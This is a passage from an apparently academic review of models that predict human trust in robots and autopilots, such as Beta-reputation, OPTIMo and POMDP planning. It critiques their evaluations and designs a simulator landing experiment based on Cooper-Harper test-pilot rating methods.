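Williams and colleagues sorted people only by *a*, so this problem isn't visible in their labels. They describe the pessimistic group as quick to lose trust and slow to gain it, since its *a* is lower when performance is bad. But a low *a* only means that trust moves quickly towards its resting level. The direction also depends on *b* and *c*. Two people with the same *a* and opposite signs of *b* would be put in the same group but respond to a successful search in opposite ways.

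### What the test errors show

Williams and colleagues calculated one error per person by squaring the difference between predicted and reported trust at each moment and averaging the squares over the second session. They then compared only the largest error under each model.

The largest error can shrink while most predictions get worse. For example, one model's errors for three people might be 1, 1 and 10, and another's 4, 4 and 8. The second model has a smaller maximum error but a larger average error, 5.3 against 4. An engineer most worried about badly misjudging someone might prefer the second model, but for most purposes we would want the average as well.

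The largest error in a group also depends on the group's size. Williams and colleagues found that the largest errors in the pessimistic and optimistic groups were smaller than the largest error from the models fitted to individuals. They suggest that the individual models had learned quirks of the first session that didn't recur in the second. That is plausible, and it would be a good reason to pool data from similar people. But if each group's figure covers only its own members, the largest errors among 16 people and among 4 people are being compared with the largest error among everyone. Even if all the models were equally accurate, the worst-predicted person would be in the ambivalent group 59% of the time, and the largest errors in the other two groups would then be smaller.

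The comparison with the model for everyone is more convincing. The three groups together include all the people in the analysis, and each group had a smaller maximum error than that model, so the worst error fell when each person got their group's parameters. This result still concerns only the largest errors, and placing people in groups required data from their own first session. Williams and colleagues suggest that classifying a new person may be easier than fitting a complete model for them, but they did not test this.

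They also didn't compare the switched model with an ordinary linear rule that has one set of parameters. Every model they compared could switch, so their test can't show whether departing from a linear rule improves predictions of trust, a question they raise early on. Adding trust from two steps earlier made little difference for any participant, so the latest value seems to contain most of the useful history.

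That value may contain nearly all the information in the model. Most of the estimates of *a* are very close to 1, so predicted trust changes little from one step to the next. The steps are short, apparently one second each, so predicted trust can still change over longer periods. With *a* at 0.998 per second, 89% of the old value remains after a minute, and at 0.971 only 17% does.

The recording method also pushes *a* towards 1. If a participant reports trust once every 45 seconds and the computer holds the value steady in between, the recorded value is unchanged in at least 44 of every 45 seconds, whatever the person feels. Williams and colleagues did not compare the model with a persistence forecast, which would be necessary to show that *b* and *c* improve its predictions.

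## Models that treat trust as a probability

In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) proposed a model in which each event changes a person's trust less as they gain experience with the robot. Under a linear rule, by contrast, a failed landing lowers a pilot's trust from 0.8 by the same amount whether she has watched five landings or five hundred.

### The Beta model

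Guo and Yang treat a person's trust after each event as a random value between 0 and 1. It follows a Beta distribution, a family of curves that never leave that range. Two positive numbers, α and β, set the shape of the curve, and predicted trust is its average:

predicted trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. These amounts, or gains, and the starting values of α and β differ from person to person, so the model has four parameters for each person.

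Suppose a pilot starts with α = 6 and β = 4, and her gains are 1 for a success and 3 for a failure.

| What she sees | α | β | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| One success | 7 | 4 | 0.64 |
| A failure after that success | 7 | 7 | 0.50 |
| 40 successes instead | 46 | 4 | 0.92 |
| A failure after those 40 | 46 | 7 | 0.87 |

The early failure costs 0.14 and the late one 0.05.

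Guo and Yang designed the model around three patterns found in earlier experiments. Yang and colleagues call these patterns continuity, negativity bias and stabilization. Continuity means that trust changes gradually because it depends heavily on its level a moment earlier. The model has this property because α and β carry over from one event to the next.

Negativity bias means that failures change trust more than successes do. In an experiment by Manzey's group, people had 20 good experiences with an automated aid and one or two bad ones, and their trust fell sharply after the bad ones. The Beta model reproduces this bias at some levels of trust if the failure gain is larger than the success gain. With the pilot's gains and an α and β that add up to 10, a failure changes trust more than a success does only when trust is above about 0.28. At a trust of 0.20, a success raises trust by 0.07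 and a failure lowers it by 0.05.

Stabilization means that an average person's trust settles down over repeated use of the same system. If the system succeeds a constant share *r* of the time, predicted trust approaches

*r* × success gain / (*r* × success gain + (1 − *r*) × failure gain)

For an autopilot that succeeds on 90% of landings, this comes to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. The model can therefore represent a pilot who trusts a good autopilot too little for years, which a simple weighted average of past performance can't do.

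A linear rule also settles when performance is steady, so settling alone is no reason to prefer the Beta model. The Beta model's distinctive claim is that each new event changes trust less as experience accumulates. After her 40 successes, the pilot would have to see 14 failed landings in a row before her predicted trust fell to 0.50. I doubt any real pilot would need that many failures to lose that much trust.

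Guo and Yang explicitly assume that the robot's ability stays constant, so they didn't build the model for a software update that ruins the autopilot. One remedy is to let old experience fade, such as by shrinking α and β by 10% before each trust update. Three failures would then bring the pilot's trust below 0.50. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues, 2024) fits a constant for how strongly trust depends on its history. But fading also removes much of what made the model different. If the two gains are equal, the faded version soon turns back into a weighted average of past performance.

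### How well the Beta model predicted ratings

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people from an earlier experiment. Each person steered four simulated drones with a joystick and checked the drones' images for threats, but could see only one of the two displays at a time. The drones flagged possible threats with 70%, 80% or 90% reliability. Everyone did 100 trials in about an hour and rated their trust after each one.

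The test held out one person at a time. The model used the other 38 people's ratings to estimate which parameter values were common. It then adjusted those values to fit the held-out person, using that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. For each trial from 11 to 100, the model predicted the rating from the drones' record and the ratings it had received so far.

The paper measures accuracy by root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared prediction error. (Its formula leaves out the squaring, which must be a misprint, since errors in opposite directions would cancel.) The model's error averaged 0.072 across the 39 people, or about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's time-series model and 0.139 for the OPTIMo model.

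Guo and Yang altered both rival models to use only the drones' performance history. This change matters most for OPTIMo, which normally also learns from the moments when a person takes over. The result shows that the Beta model makes better use of a record of successes and failures on this task, but it might not beat the full OPTIMo where people can intervene.

The choice of data also favoured the Beta model. The evidence that trust stabilizes came from this same drone experiment, so a model built to reproduce that pattern was likely to do well on the data.

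Recent ratings seem to have contributed a lot to the model's accuracy. Its error was 0.059 when it received a rating every second trial and 0.085 when it received one every 25 trials. Extending the initial run of ratings from 5 trials to 40 helped less, reducing the error from 0.076 to 0.068. If people's trust had mostly settled, a persistence forecast that repeated the last known rating might have done nearly as well, but Guo and Yang didn't include one.

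The errors also varied a lot between people, with a standard deviation of 0.053. Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" behaved roughly as the model predicts, "oscillators" gave ratings that swung widely, and "disbelievers" reported low trust throughout. The sorting used each person's average trust (on a logarithmic scale) and the model's error for that person. Oscillators are therefore defined partly by how badly the model predicts them, and the label can't be used to explain those errors.

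One possible reason is that α + β determines both how slowly trust changes and how widely ratings should spread around the prediction. A larger total slows the change and narrows the Beta curve. The pilot's curve has a standard deviation of 0.15 at the start and 0.04 after 40 successes. The model has no separate parameter for noisy answers, so it doesn't fit someone whose trust has settled but who marks the scale carelessly.

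### OPTIMo and the evidence from takeovers

*OPTIMo* (Xu and Dudek, 2015) introduced the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo), and *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) describes it in full. The robot stores a probability for each possible level of its supervisor's trust and updates these probabilities every few seconds.

Each revision has two steps. First, the robot shifts the belief up or down according to its own recent performance, using a linear rule with some random spread. Then it compares each possible level of trust with what the supervisor just did, and gives more weight to the levels that make this behaviour likely. The evidence can be a takeover, a press of a "trust gained" or "trust lost" button, or an occasional full rating. In one equation:

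new belief(T) ∝ Σ P(evidence | T, T′) × P(T | T′, performance) × old belief(T′)

T is trust now and T′ is trust one step earlier. The sum covers every possible value of T′, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

As an example of the second step, suppose the supervisor's trust can only be 0.8 or 0.4. After the first step, the robot gives a 70% chance that it is 0.8 and a 30% chance that it is 0.4. She takes over 10% of the time at the higher level and 50% at the lower. If she now takes over, the robot multiplies the chance of each level by the chance of a takeover at that level, which gives 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The chance that her trust is low rises to 0.15 / 0.22, or 68%, and the robot's best estimate of her trust falls from 0.68 to about 0.53.

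This inference depends on why people take over. OPTIMo has a term for outside causes, such as a supervisor who steers the drone towards a new target, but someone has to indicate in its input when such a cause is present. Otherwise the model will count a raised threshold as lowered trust.

Xu tested OPTIMo with 21 robotics researchers who supervised a simulated drone as it followed highways, forest paths and coastlines. Each did ten sessions of about a minute and gave a full rating after each one. Xu fitted a separate model to each person's first five sessions and predicted their ratings in the last five.

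| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| OPTIMo, updated once per session | 0.12 |
| Time-series model, one fit for everyone | 0.14 |
| OPTIMo, updated every 3 seconds | 0.16 |
| Time-series model, fitted to each person | 0.32 |

OPTIMo's large advantage is over the time-series model fitted to individuals, which had only five ratings per person to learn from. The pooled time-series model did slightly better than the fast version of OPTIMo, but it was also given a measure of how often the drone lost sight of its target, which a working robot usually wouldn't have. The time-series model beat OPTIMo in Guo and Yang's comparison but lost to the best version of OPTIMo in Xu's. Each new model did best in its own creators' test, so an independent test would be useful.

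For each person, Xu also calculated the correlation between predicted and reported trust. It was significant for a third of the people, and their correlations averaged about 0.9. That average was bound to be high, because with five ratings per person, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 to count as significant by Xu's standard.

Another of Xu's findings is a problem for the whole approach. When participants repeated the same scenarios, they took over about as often as the first time, but their trust ratings changed, a change that takeovers alone would not have shown.

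As Xu describes it, OPTIMo keeps its predictions between 0 and 1 without cutting them off, because its belief covers only that range. This contradicts Guo and Yang's claim that only their model does so.

### Robots that plan around estimated trust

A robot that can estimate a person's trust can use the estimate to choose its actions. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built such a robot in *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* to clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass off a table. The person could let the robot pick up each object or step in and do it. The robot planned with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. In this case, the hidden part was the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7.

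The robot estimates trust much as OPTIMo does, by shifting its belief after each outcome and giving more weight to levels of trust that would explain the person's choice. The new part is a formula for that choice:

P(person lets the robot continue) = 1 / (1 + e^(−V)), where V = *b* × (points for success) + (1 − *b*) × (points for failure)

*b* is the person's belief that the robot will succeed, which depends on trust. Moving the glass earns 3 points, and breaking it loses 9. If *b* is 0.7, V is −0.6 and the person lets the robot continue 35% of the time. If *b* is 0.9, V is 1.8 and the person lets it continue 86% of the time. Dropping a sealed bottle loses no points, so people have little reason to stop the robot when it moves one. The formula separates the effect of trust from the effect of the stakes, which a takeover log can't do by itself.

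Chen and colleagues fitted the model to data from 76 people and then compared two robots. The trust-aware robot moved the bottles first and the glass last. The other robot ignored trust and started with the glass, which was worth the most points. Participants intervened on the glass less often with the trust-aware robot, by 31% in an online experiment with 201 people and by 71% in a laboratory experiment with 20 people. Teams with the trust-aware robot also scored significantly more points in both experiments.

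This is good evidence that the order matters, but weaker evidence that estimating trust helps, because a designer could have told the robot to start with the safest objects. The robot also never failed in these experiments, so they don't show how it would handle lost trust.

The fit to people's choices also gives little support for including trust in the model. Adding trust took four more parameters and improved the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by about 3, from −156.40 to −153.37. Under Akaike's criterion, a common rule for comparing models, each extra parameter must improve the log-likelihood by at least one, so the model without trust would rank higher.

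Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, did include robot failures. Their simulated robot collected objects from grocery shelves and could ask its supervisor for help. It succeeded on 97% of easy picks and 75% of hard ones. Their model has only two levels of trust, high and low, and they estimated the probability of moving between them from the behaviour of 33 people.

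A failure on an easy pick moved people from high to low trust with a probability of 0.71, compared with 0.33 for a hard pick. A success on a hard pick restored high trust with a probability of 0.64, but a success on an easy one had no effect. A model with only one gain for failures and one for successes can't reproduce this pattern. Mangalindan and colleagues also suggest that asking for help with a hard pick can raise trust, but the estimated probability is 0.13 with a standard error of 0.17, so the true effect could easily be zero.

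The resulting robot asked for help on hard picks unless it estimated at least a 73% probability that trust was high. In a second experiment with 18 people, its median score was 84, compared with 69 for a robot that ignored trust and never asked for help. The difference is large but hard to interpret for two reasons.

The first is luck. Each person did 20 easy and 20 hard picks, with 3 points for a success, −4 for a failure and 1 for asking. At the success rates of the first experiment, no robot could average more than about 81 points, even if nobody interrupted it.

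The choice of baseline matters more. Mangalindan and colleagues estimate that a robot that ignored trust could expect 1.02 points from trying a hard pick and 1 point from asking, so a robot that always asked on hard picks would have been almost as reasonable a baseline. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the gain came from estimating trust or just from asking more often.

### Does experience make trust harder to move?

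Chen and colleagues found that the same success raised people's trust more early in the task than later on, which gives the Beta model some support. But trust had usually risen by then, and under a linear rule, a success can also add less when trust is already high.

Later data on failures suggest the opposite. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports average trust on a 100-point scale as a robot succeeded, failed and apologised in each of two tasks. In the first task, trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after the success and fell to 57.0 after the failure. In the second, it fell from 74.2 to 54.1 after the failure, a drop of 20.1 points, slightly larger than the 19.5-point drop in the first.

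We can choose gains that make the Beta model match the averages from the first task exactly. Because trust was already high when the failure happened, the failure gain is only about 6% larger than the success gain, even though trust fell much more than it rose. With those gains, the model predicts that the second failure would lower trust by about 13 points, well short of 20.

That is a rough check on group averages, and the experiment wasn't designed for it. The robot showed a happy face when it succeeded and apologised between the tasks. People may also treat a new task as a partly fresh start, in which case the model needs a rule for how much experience carries over, and it doesn't have one.

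Dagdanov and colleagues also extended the Beta model. Their version updates trust at each of the 20 steps of a tile-carrying task, using a continuous score for how closely the robot arm's movements match a human demonstration. This could detect a loss of trust before the task ends. But people rated their trust only after each task, so their ratings can be used to test only the model's final prediction for each task.

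### What the fitted number measures

A trust value of 0.7 means different things in these models. In the Beta model, it is a prediction that the person will give a rating of 0.7. In Mangalindan and colleagues' model, it is a 70% chance that the person's trust is high, so it partly describes how unsure the robot is.

Mangalindan and colleagues tested whether their hidden state represents trust by comparing it with participants' trust ratings from 0 to 10, which they had not used to fit the model. The median probability of high trust rose with the rating, and they call the two "isomorphic". *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* draws the same conclusion from its 2025 data, after averaging ratings and estimates over sets of three trials. These comparisons are encouraging, since the hidden state could have been unrelated to what people said. But medians don't show how much individuals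 vary, and the curve that Mangalindan and colleagues fitted is nearly flat at the top, with a probability of 0.86 for a rating of 6 and 0.88 for a rating of 10. The hidden state can distinguish low from moderate trust but barely distinguishes moderate from complete trust.

The Beta model is fitted directly to ratings, so its trust values represent whatever the ratings measure. If both gains were 1, its formula would be a standard way to estimate a success rate, and the pilot's starting values would mean that she behaves as if she had already seen six successes and four failures. With her actual gains, her trust in an autopilot that succeeds 90% of the time settles at 0.75. The same four parameters would fit a pilot who expects only 75 good landings in 100, one who expects 90 but feels uneasy because a failed landing is much worse than a good one is pleasant, and one who never marks a scale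 above three-quarters.

Four of the drone participants rated their trust close to zero almost throughout, although the drones were at least 70% reliable. They are unlikely to have expected nearly every alert to be wrong, so their ratings seem more likely to reflect an attitude or a rating habit.

The drone experiment may already contain data that would help, because participants also rated how reliable they thought the drones were after every trial. Researchers could fit the Beta model to those ratings too and compare the parameters. If a person's reliability ratings settle near 0.9 and her trust ratings near 0.75, the model of her trust isn't measuring expected success. Separating her attitude from her rating habits would still take another measure.

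How researchers convert ratings into numbers also affects the parameters. Dagdanov and colleagues convert ratings of 4, 5, 6 and 7 on a 7-point scale to 50%, 70%, 90% and 100%, so a fall from 7 to 6 counts as 10 percentage points and a fall from 5 to 4 counts as 20.

A robot that plans around human trust may need more than a good measure of overall trust. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues had 400 people decide whether to let a simulated drone search for targets, then whether to let it map terrain and fight fires. Their overall trust ratings did not by themselves determine what they delegated. Their decisions also depended on what they thought the drone could do and what they thought it was trying to achieve, and these two beliefs seemed to carry over to new tasks separately. Someone who thinks a drone is skilled but reckless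 might let it map a field but not fight a fire, while a robot that tracks a single trust value would predict the same decision for both tasks.

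## Designing a repeatable test

The conflicting results for OPTIMo and the time-series model involved different people, tasks and model versions, so we can't tell what caused the conflict. To find out which model predicts trust better, researchers need a task they can repeat with the same events.

In a repeatable test of automatic landing, every approach has to start at the same height, speed and distance from the runway, in the same weather. The autopilot's errors have to be scripted. Every pilot needs the same briefing and displays, because a pilot who knows why the autopilot drifts may react differently from one who doesn't. Pilots also have to rate their trust during the landing, whereas the Ribbit crew rated theirs afterwards from recordings.

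If one landing goes badly, the participant begins the next with less trust, even though the aircraft starts from the same point. The researcher can't reset her trust between landings, so repeating a trust test means repeating the whole sequence.

### Why results from different settings don't add up

Cameron and colleagues argue that researchers can't clearly compare trust experiments done in different contexts. Part of the problem is what they call silent factors, which affect people's choices but go unrecorded. Examples include the extra work that comes with a fault and the mental effort of deciding whether to use the automation. If trust falls by 10 points after a fault in one experiment and 20 in another, the second group may simply have been busier.

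Cameron and colleagues recommend designing the experiment around the person who will use the machine and the job it does. They also suggest drawing a statechart, a diagram of a system's possible states and the events that move it between them. A statechart of a landing would show that a pilot who takes over also has to manage the throttle. The researcher could then record that extra work or give it to someone else.

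If every context needs its own experiment, the results may never combine into general findings. A shared task would help. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, call for standard testbeds that many research teams can use. They also cite an earlier review of 76 studies of human-autonomy teams, most of which took place in laboratories.

| Setting | Control over events | Realism | Danger | Cost |
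|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory task, such as the juice plant | Almost complete | Low | None | Low, so hundreds of people can take part |
| Flight or driving simulator | Almost complete | Moderate to high | None | Moderate, with hours of supervised time per person |
| Real flight | Limited by weather, traffic and safety | Complete | Real | High, so often only a few pilots |

The setting can change people's behaviour even when the machine is the same. Cameron and colleagues describe an experiment in which a robot asked people to put books in the rubbish. People were more likely to comply when the robot was in the room than when it was on a video screen.

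A simulator seems the best place for the main test of a landing. Laboratory tasks can cheaply eliminate poor models beforehand, and a few real flights can show whether the simulator results also apply in the air. Wang and colleagues report that the Ribbit team flew every test in simulation before the aircraft, so a similar team could run the same script in both.

### How test pilots rate an aircraft

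Aviation already has a way of turning a pilot's opinion into a number that other teams can check. Test pilots use the Cooper-Harper scale to rate handling qualities, meaning how easily and precisely a pilot can fly an aircraft in a given task. Cooper and Harper (1969), in *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities*, built the scale around three questions:

1. Is the aircraft controllable? If not, the rating is 10.
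2. Can the pilot achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload? If not, the rating is 7, 8 or 9.
3. Is the aircraft satisfactory without improvement? If not, the rating is 4, 5 or 6. If it is, the rating is 1, 2 or 3.

The pilot then chooses among the remaining numbers by reading short descriptions. A 4, for instance, means that there are "minor but annoying deficiencies" and that the pilot needs moderate extra effort to reach the desired performance.

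The answers mean little until someone defines the task and what counts as adequate. *Cooper-Harper Experience Report for Spacecraft Handling Qualities Applications* (Bailey, Jackson and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of an offset landing. The pilot approaches about 300 feet to one side of the runway, then swerves into line at a height of 200 feet and lands.

| Measure | Desired | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
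| Touchdown distance past the start of the runway | 1,000 to 1,500 feet | 750 to 2,250 feet |
| Distance from the centreline | Within 10 feet | Within 27 feet |
| Rate of descent at touchdown | Below 4 feet per second | Below 7 feet per second |

The swerve matters because a pilot can hide an aircraft's faults by flying gently. For the same reason, Bailey and colleagues warn that ratings will vary if some pilots swerve sharply and others drift across.

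The US Army's helicopter standard defines 23 manoeuvres and requires at least three pilots to rate each one. *Some Lessons Learned in Three Years with ADS-33C* (Key, Blanken and Hoh, 1993) describes how the army made the manoeuvres more repeatable. The original hover test required pilots to stay within 3 feet of a point for 30 seconds but did not assess how they got there, which was often the harder part. In the new version, the pilot approaches diagonally at 6 to 10 knots and must reach a steady hover within 3 seconds of starting to slow down. Simple markers on the ground show the pilot and observers whether the helicopter is within the limits.

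The team then gave the written instructions to two pilots who hadn't helped develop the manoeuvres and asked them to fly from the text alone. A trust experiment could easily copy this check.

### How well pilots agree

Pilots agree fairly well when the aircraft is good. In simulator hover tests by Key and colleagues, five pilots gave one set of controls an average rating of 2.8, with a 90% confidence range of 2.4 to 3.2. Four pilots gave a worse version an average of 5.0, with a wider range of 3.9 to 6.1.

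Bailey and colleagues also find that pilots disagree more in the middle of the scale. In one programme, some aircraft rolled so abruptly that pilots had to move the controls very smoothly, although they could still achieve the desired performance. Some pilots rated these aircraft 4 and others 7. They described the same fault in their comments but disagreed about whether it merely warranted improvement or required it.

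Cooper and Harper usually blame large disagreements on poor preparation, such as an unclear task. Key and colleagues explain the scatter in early ratings the same way. They may be right, but the explanation is convenient, since a researcher can find something unclear in almost any briefing. The ratings of 4 and 7 suggest that some disagreement will remain even when everyone understands the task.

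To measure how much a pilot's ratings of the same test vary, researchers can have her repeat the test and rate it again without telling her that it is a repeat. Bailey and colleagues say that teams typically repeat 10 to 20% of their tests this way. *Inter- and Intra- Pilot Rating Variability during Dynamic Interface Simulations* (2023) describes a similar method for simulated helicopter landings on ships, with a few repeated wind conditions among many slightly different ones.

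### What carries over to trust

Most of the procedure carries over: a defined task, visible limits, one briefing for everyone, hidden repeats and ratings given immediately. Pilots' comments are also worth collecting, because they can reveal that a low rating was caused by the seat or the radio.

A Cooper-Harper rating can't serve directly as a trust rating, because it combines the aircraft's performance with the pilot's effort, and a trust rating should leave out effort. Payne and Harris, in *A psychometric approach to the development of a multidimensional scale*, had 141 test pilots assess their aircraft in seven common manoeuvres. Five aspects of handling predicted the Cooper-Harper ratings, but which of the five mattered depended on the manoeuvre. The meaning of a trust rating may likewise differ between a landing and a cruise.

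A bigger difference is the role of the pilot's memory. Cooper and Harper want each aircraft judged on its own merits, and they note that the effort of flying one aircraft tends to suppress the pilot's memory of the last. A trust researcher needs the pilot to remember earlier landings, because a dynamic model describes how they affect her trust in the next one.

The two kinds of test also need different numbers of people. Bailey and colleagues cite an experiment in which a few pilots who flew for longer gave the same typical ratings as a larger group, and better comments. That is a good reason to use few pilots when studying an aircraft. A study of how pilots' trust changes needs more pilots, because extra hours with the same few can't show how others would react.

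Bailey and colleagues also recommend evaluating automation by having pilots fly by hand every task the automation will fly, take over partway through a task, and take over after the automation fails. The experiment below includes all three.

### A landing experiment

The task is the automatic landing specified earlier, in which the aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the centreline. The pilot sits in a simulator with a disengage switch and a display of the planned and actual paths.

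At about 600 feet, the autopilot drifts 0, 15 or 45 metres to one side. It always corrects the 15-metre drift but corrects the 45-metre drift only half the time. The other half, it lands 8 metres from the centreline, which counts as a failure. If the large drift always ended in failure, pilots would soon learn to answer "0" whenever they saw it, and their ratings would show only that they could read the display.

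Risk and performance have to vary separately, so the two levels of risk differ only in what happens after a mistake. The runway is 20 metres wide at both levels, with flat grass beyond its edges at low risk and a deep ditch at high risk. At high risk, the pilot also loses part of a cash bonus for any failed landing, whether automatic or manual.

Three sizes of drift and two levels of risk make six combinations. Each pilot sees each combination eight times, in a mixed order in which each size of drift follows every other size about equally often.

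| Landings | Per pilot |
|---|---|
| Practice, not analysed | 4 |
| Automatic: 3 drifts × 2 risks × 8 repeats | 48 |
| Manual: 4 at each level of risk | 8 |
| Total | 60 |

Each landing takes four minutes, including the reset, so each pilot's 60 landings take four hours, which the researcher can split between two days. With 36 pilots, the experiment takes 144 hours of simulator time and produces 1,728 automatic landings.

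Twenty-four of the pilots answer one question three times per landing: out of 100 landings like this one, with nobody touching the controls, how many would succeed? They answer at 1,000 feet, at 400 feet, after the drift has developed, and once they have seen the result. The other 12 answer only before the first landing and after the last. Before each manual landing, every pilot also says how many out of 100 she would land successfully herself.

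The computer logs every takeover, where the pilot looks, and whether her hand is on her lap, near the switch or on it. The handover to manual control has to be smooth, since a pilot who expects a jolt has a reason to leave the autopilot on. The army's helicopter standard, *ADS-33E-PRF*, similarly requires that intentional switches between control modes not cause objectionable movements.

After every automatic landing, the screen shows where the autopilot landed or, if the pilot took over, where it would have landed. Without this feedback, a pilot who takes over often would see fewer of the autopilot's successes and failures than one who never does, and their trust would differ partly for that reason. Real cockpits don't give this feedback, so the experiment may overstate how quickly trust recovers after a takeover.

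| Comparison | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| Ratings at 400 feet after drifts of 0, 15 and 45 metres, at the same risk | How much trust each size of error costs |
| Ratings at 1,000 feet above grass and above the ditch | Whether the rating picks up risk as well as trust. It shouldn't change |
| Takeovers above grass and above the ditch, with the same drift and similar ratings | How far risk raises the trust threshold |
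| Final ratings after 45-metre drifts that ended well and badly | How much the outcome matters when the error is the same |
| Ratings on the first, second and third landings after a failure, if no other failure occurs | How quickly trust recovers |
| Takeovers by pilots with similar trust but different confidence in their own landings | How much self-confidence affects dependence |
| Times when the hand moves to the switch, the rating falls and the pilot takes over | Whether hand position gives early warning of a takeover |

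The autopilot succeeds in 40 of the 48 landings, or 83%, if nobody intervenes. The researcher therefore knows how trustworthy it is and can see whether each pilot's rating at 1,000 feet approaches 83. However, no airline would accept an autopilot that failed one landing in six. The researcher can learn from the experiment how frequent errors affect trust, but can learn little about a pilot whose autopilot fails for the first time in ten years.

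### How many pilots are enough

Suppose a single rating has a reliability of 0.5 and ratings have a standard deviation of 20, as in the earlier example. Random noise then has a standard deviation of about 14 points per rating. Each pilot sees each size of drift 16 times, so the noise in the difference between two of her averages is

14.1 × √(1/16 + 1/16) ≈ 5

The experiment can therefore measure the effect of a large drift on one pilot's trust to within about 10 points (1.96 × 5). The true margin is probably wider, because a bad mood can affect a whole session.

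Pilots also react differently from one another. If the true effect varies between them with a standard deviation of 10 points, testing 24 pilots gives the average effect to within about 5 points, while testing five gives it only to within 14. Having those five fly ten times as many landings would narrow the margin only to about 13, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between pilots.

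Takeover rates are harder to measure for individuals. If a pilot takes over in four of her eight landings in one combination, her true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 85%. The experiment can estimate how risk affects takeovers across the group, but it can't precisely estimate each pilot's threshold.

### What can go wrong

Learning is easy to mistake for a change in trust. One of the pilots in Key and colleagues' hover tests gave the same controls a 4.5 on his first flight and a 3 on his second, later the same day. In the landing experiment, pilots may take over more often late in the day because they have become better at landing the simulator. If so, they would make smaller errors and be more self-confident in the manual landings.

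Fatigue would show up as slower answers, less precise manual landings and long runs of identical ratings. It should also mostly disappear overnight, while learning should carry over to the second day.

Some pilots will guess the test's pattern. They may start watching the path display at 650 feet, before anything has happened, or lower their ratings after several good landings because they think a failure is due. Varying the side and exact height of the drift makes it harder to predict. Bailey and colleagues recommend that pilots not know the technical details of what they are testing. I would also hide the order of the landings from whoever talks to the pilots, since a change in tone could reveal that a large drift is coming.

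Answering the same questions repeatedly may itself change trust, so 12 pilots answer only at the start and end. Because the groups have only 24 and 12 pilots, their final ratings would have to differ by about 14 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The researcher should also compare takeovers, which the computer logs for both groups.

Pilots can't get hurt in a simulator, and Cooper and Harper warn that the missing anxiety can affect results. They suggest making a bad landing jolt the cockpit. The problem would be clearest if pilots took over equally often above the grass and the ditch. Risk might not affect their thresholds, or the simulated ditch might not scare them. Asking pilots how bad a failed landing would feel in each case helps to separate these explanations.

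Simulators can also make flying harder. Key and colleagues found that helicopters with good ratings in the air got worse ones in simulators, where the picture lacked the fine detail pilots use to hover. A pilot who finds the simulated runway hard to judge may leave the autopilot on because she doubts herself. Her manual landings would reveal this, particularly if the researcher also has records of her landings in a real aircraft.

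### Causing errors in real flight

A few real flights would show whether danger changes the results, but deliberately steering an aircraft off course near the ground could kill someone. The army has a safer way to change how an aircraft behaves. *Proposed Revisions to Aeronautical Design Standard* (Blanken, Tischler et al., 2019) describes a Black Hawk helicopter with computer-driven controls in the right seat and mechanical controls in the left. An operator in the cabin changes the computer's settings during flight, and a safety pilot in the left seat can take over with the mechanical controls.

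In the landing experiment, the safety pilot would know the script. The pilot being tested would know only that errors might occur, since she has to consent to them. The large drifts would happen only on practice approaches to an imaginary runway at several thousand feet. On real approaches, the team would use only the 15-metre drift, start it no lower than 600 feet, and cancel the landing if the aircraft hadn't returned to its path by 300 feet. Strong wind, other traffic or an unexpected fault would end the test. These limits are my suggestions, and a flight-safety board might well set stricter ones.

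Key and colleagues take a bolder view of dangerous manoeuvres, arguing that if one is too risky for a test pilot under controlled conditions, the army shouldn't expect ordinary pilots to fly it in combat. That is a good reason to test what users will have to do, but it doesn't justify adding errors to a landing that would otherwise have been safe.

The safety measures also remove some of the danger that the flight was supposed to add. A pilot who knows that someone beside her is guarding the controls may leave the autopilot on longer than she would alone. Real flight is therefore better for studying how trust responds to real motion and weather than for finding when a lone pilot would turn the autopilot off.

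DARPA, the US defence research agency, used a related arrangement in its Air Combat Evolution programme. A safety pilot in the front seat of a jet trainer flew the manoeuvres that an AI system called for and could refuse a dangerous command. Sensors recorded the physical responses of a second pilot in the back seat. But hard turns raise anyone's heart rate, so the recordings need to be paired with trust ratings. US Air Force researchers instead surveyed pilots who had flown with the system that automatically pulls an F-16 away from the ground. Such surveys cover real service, but each pilot has experienced different events.

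Military exercises could provide more data. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports former US Air Force secretary Frank Kendall's view that operators will come to trust semiautonomous combat aircraft through experience in the field and in simulations. But an exercise meant to build trust may leave out the failures that a test needs. If the aircraft always succeeds, trust will probably rise whether or not it is warranted.

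### Registering the predictions

Before the first pilot arrives, the researcher should put the predictions in a public registry that records the date. The entry needs the model's formula, the method for estimating its parameters, the number of pilots and the rules for excluding data. It also needs a predicted rating and takeover rate, with margins, for each of the six combinations.

For example, the entry might predict that a 45-metre drift will lower the average rating at 400 feet by 15 to 30 points, and that the ditch will change the rating at 1,000 feet by less than 5 points. If the ditch lowers it by 12 points, the prediction has failed, and the researcher can't decide afterwards that the rating was meant to include risk. He can still explore the data for other patterns, as long as he labels them as ideas for the next experiment.

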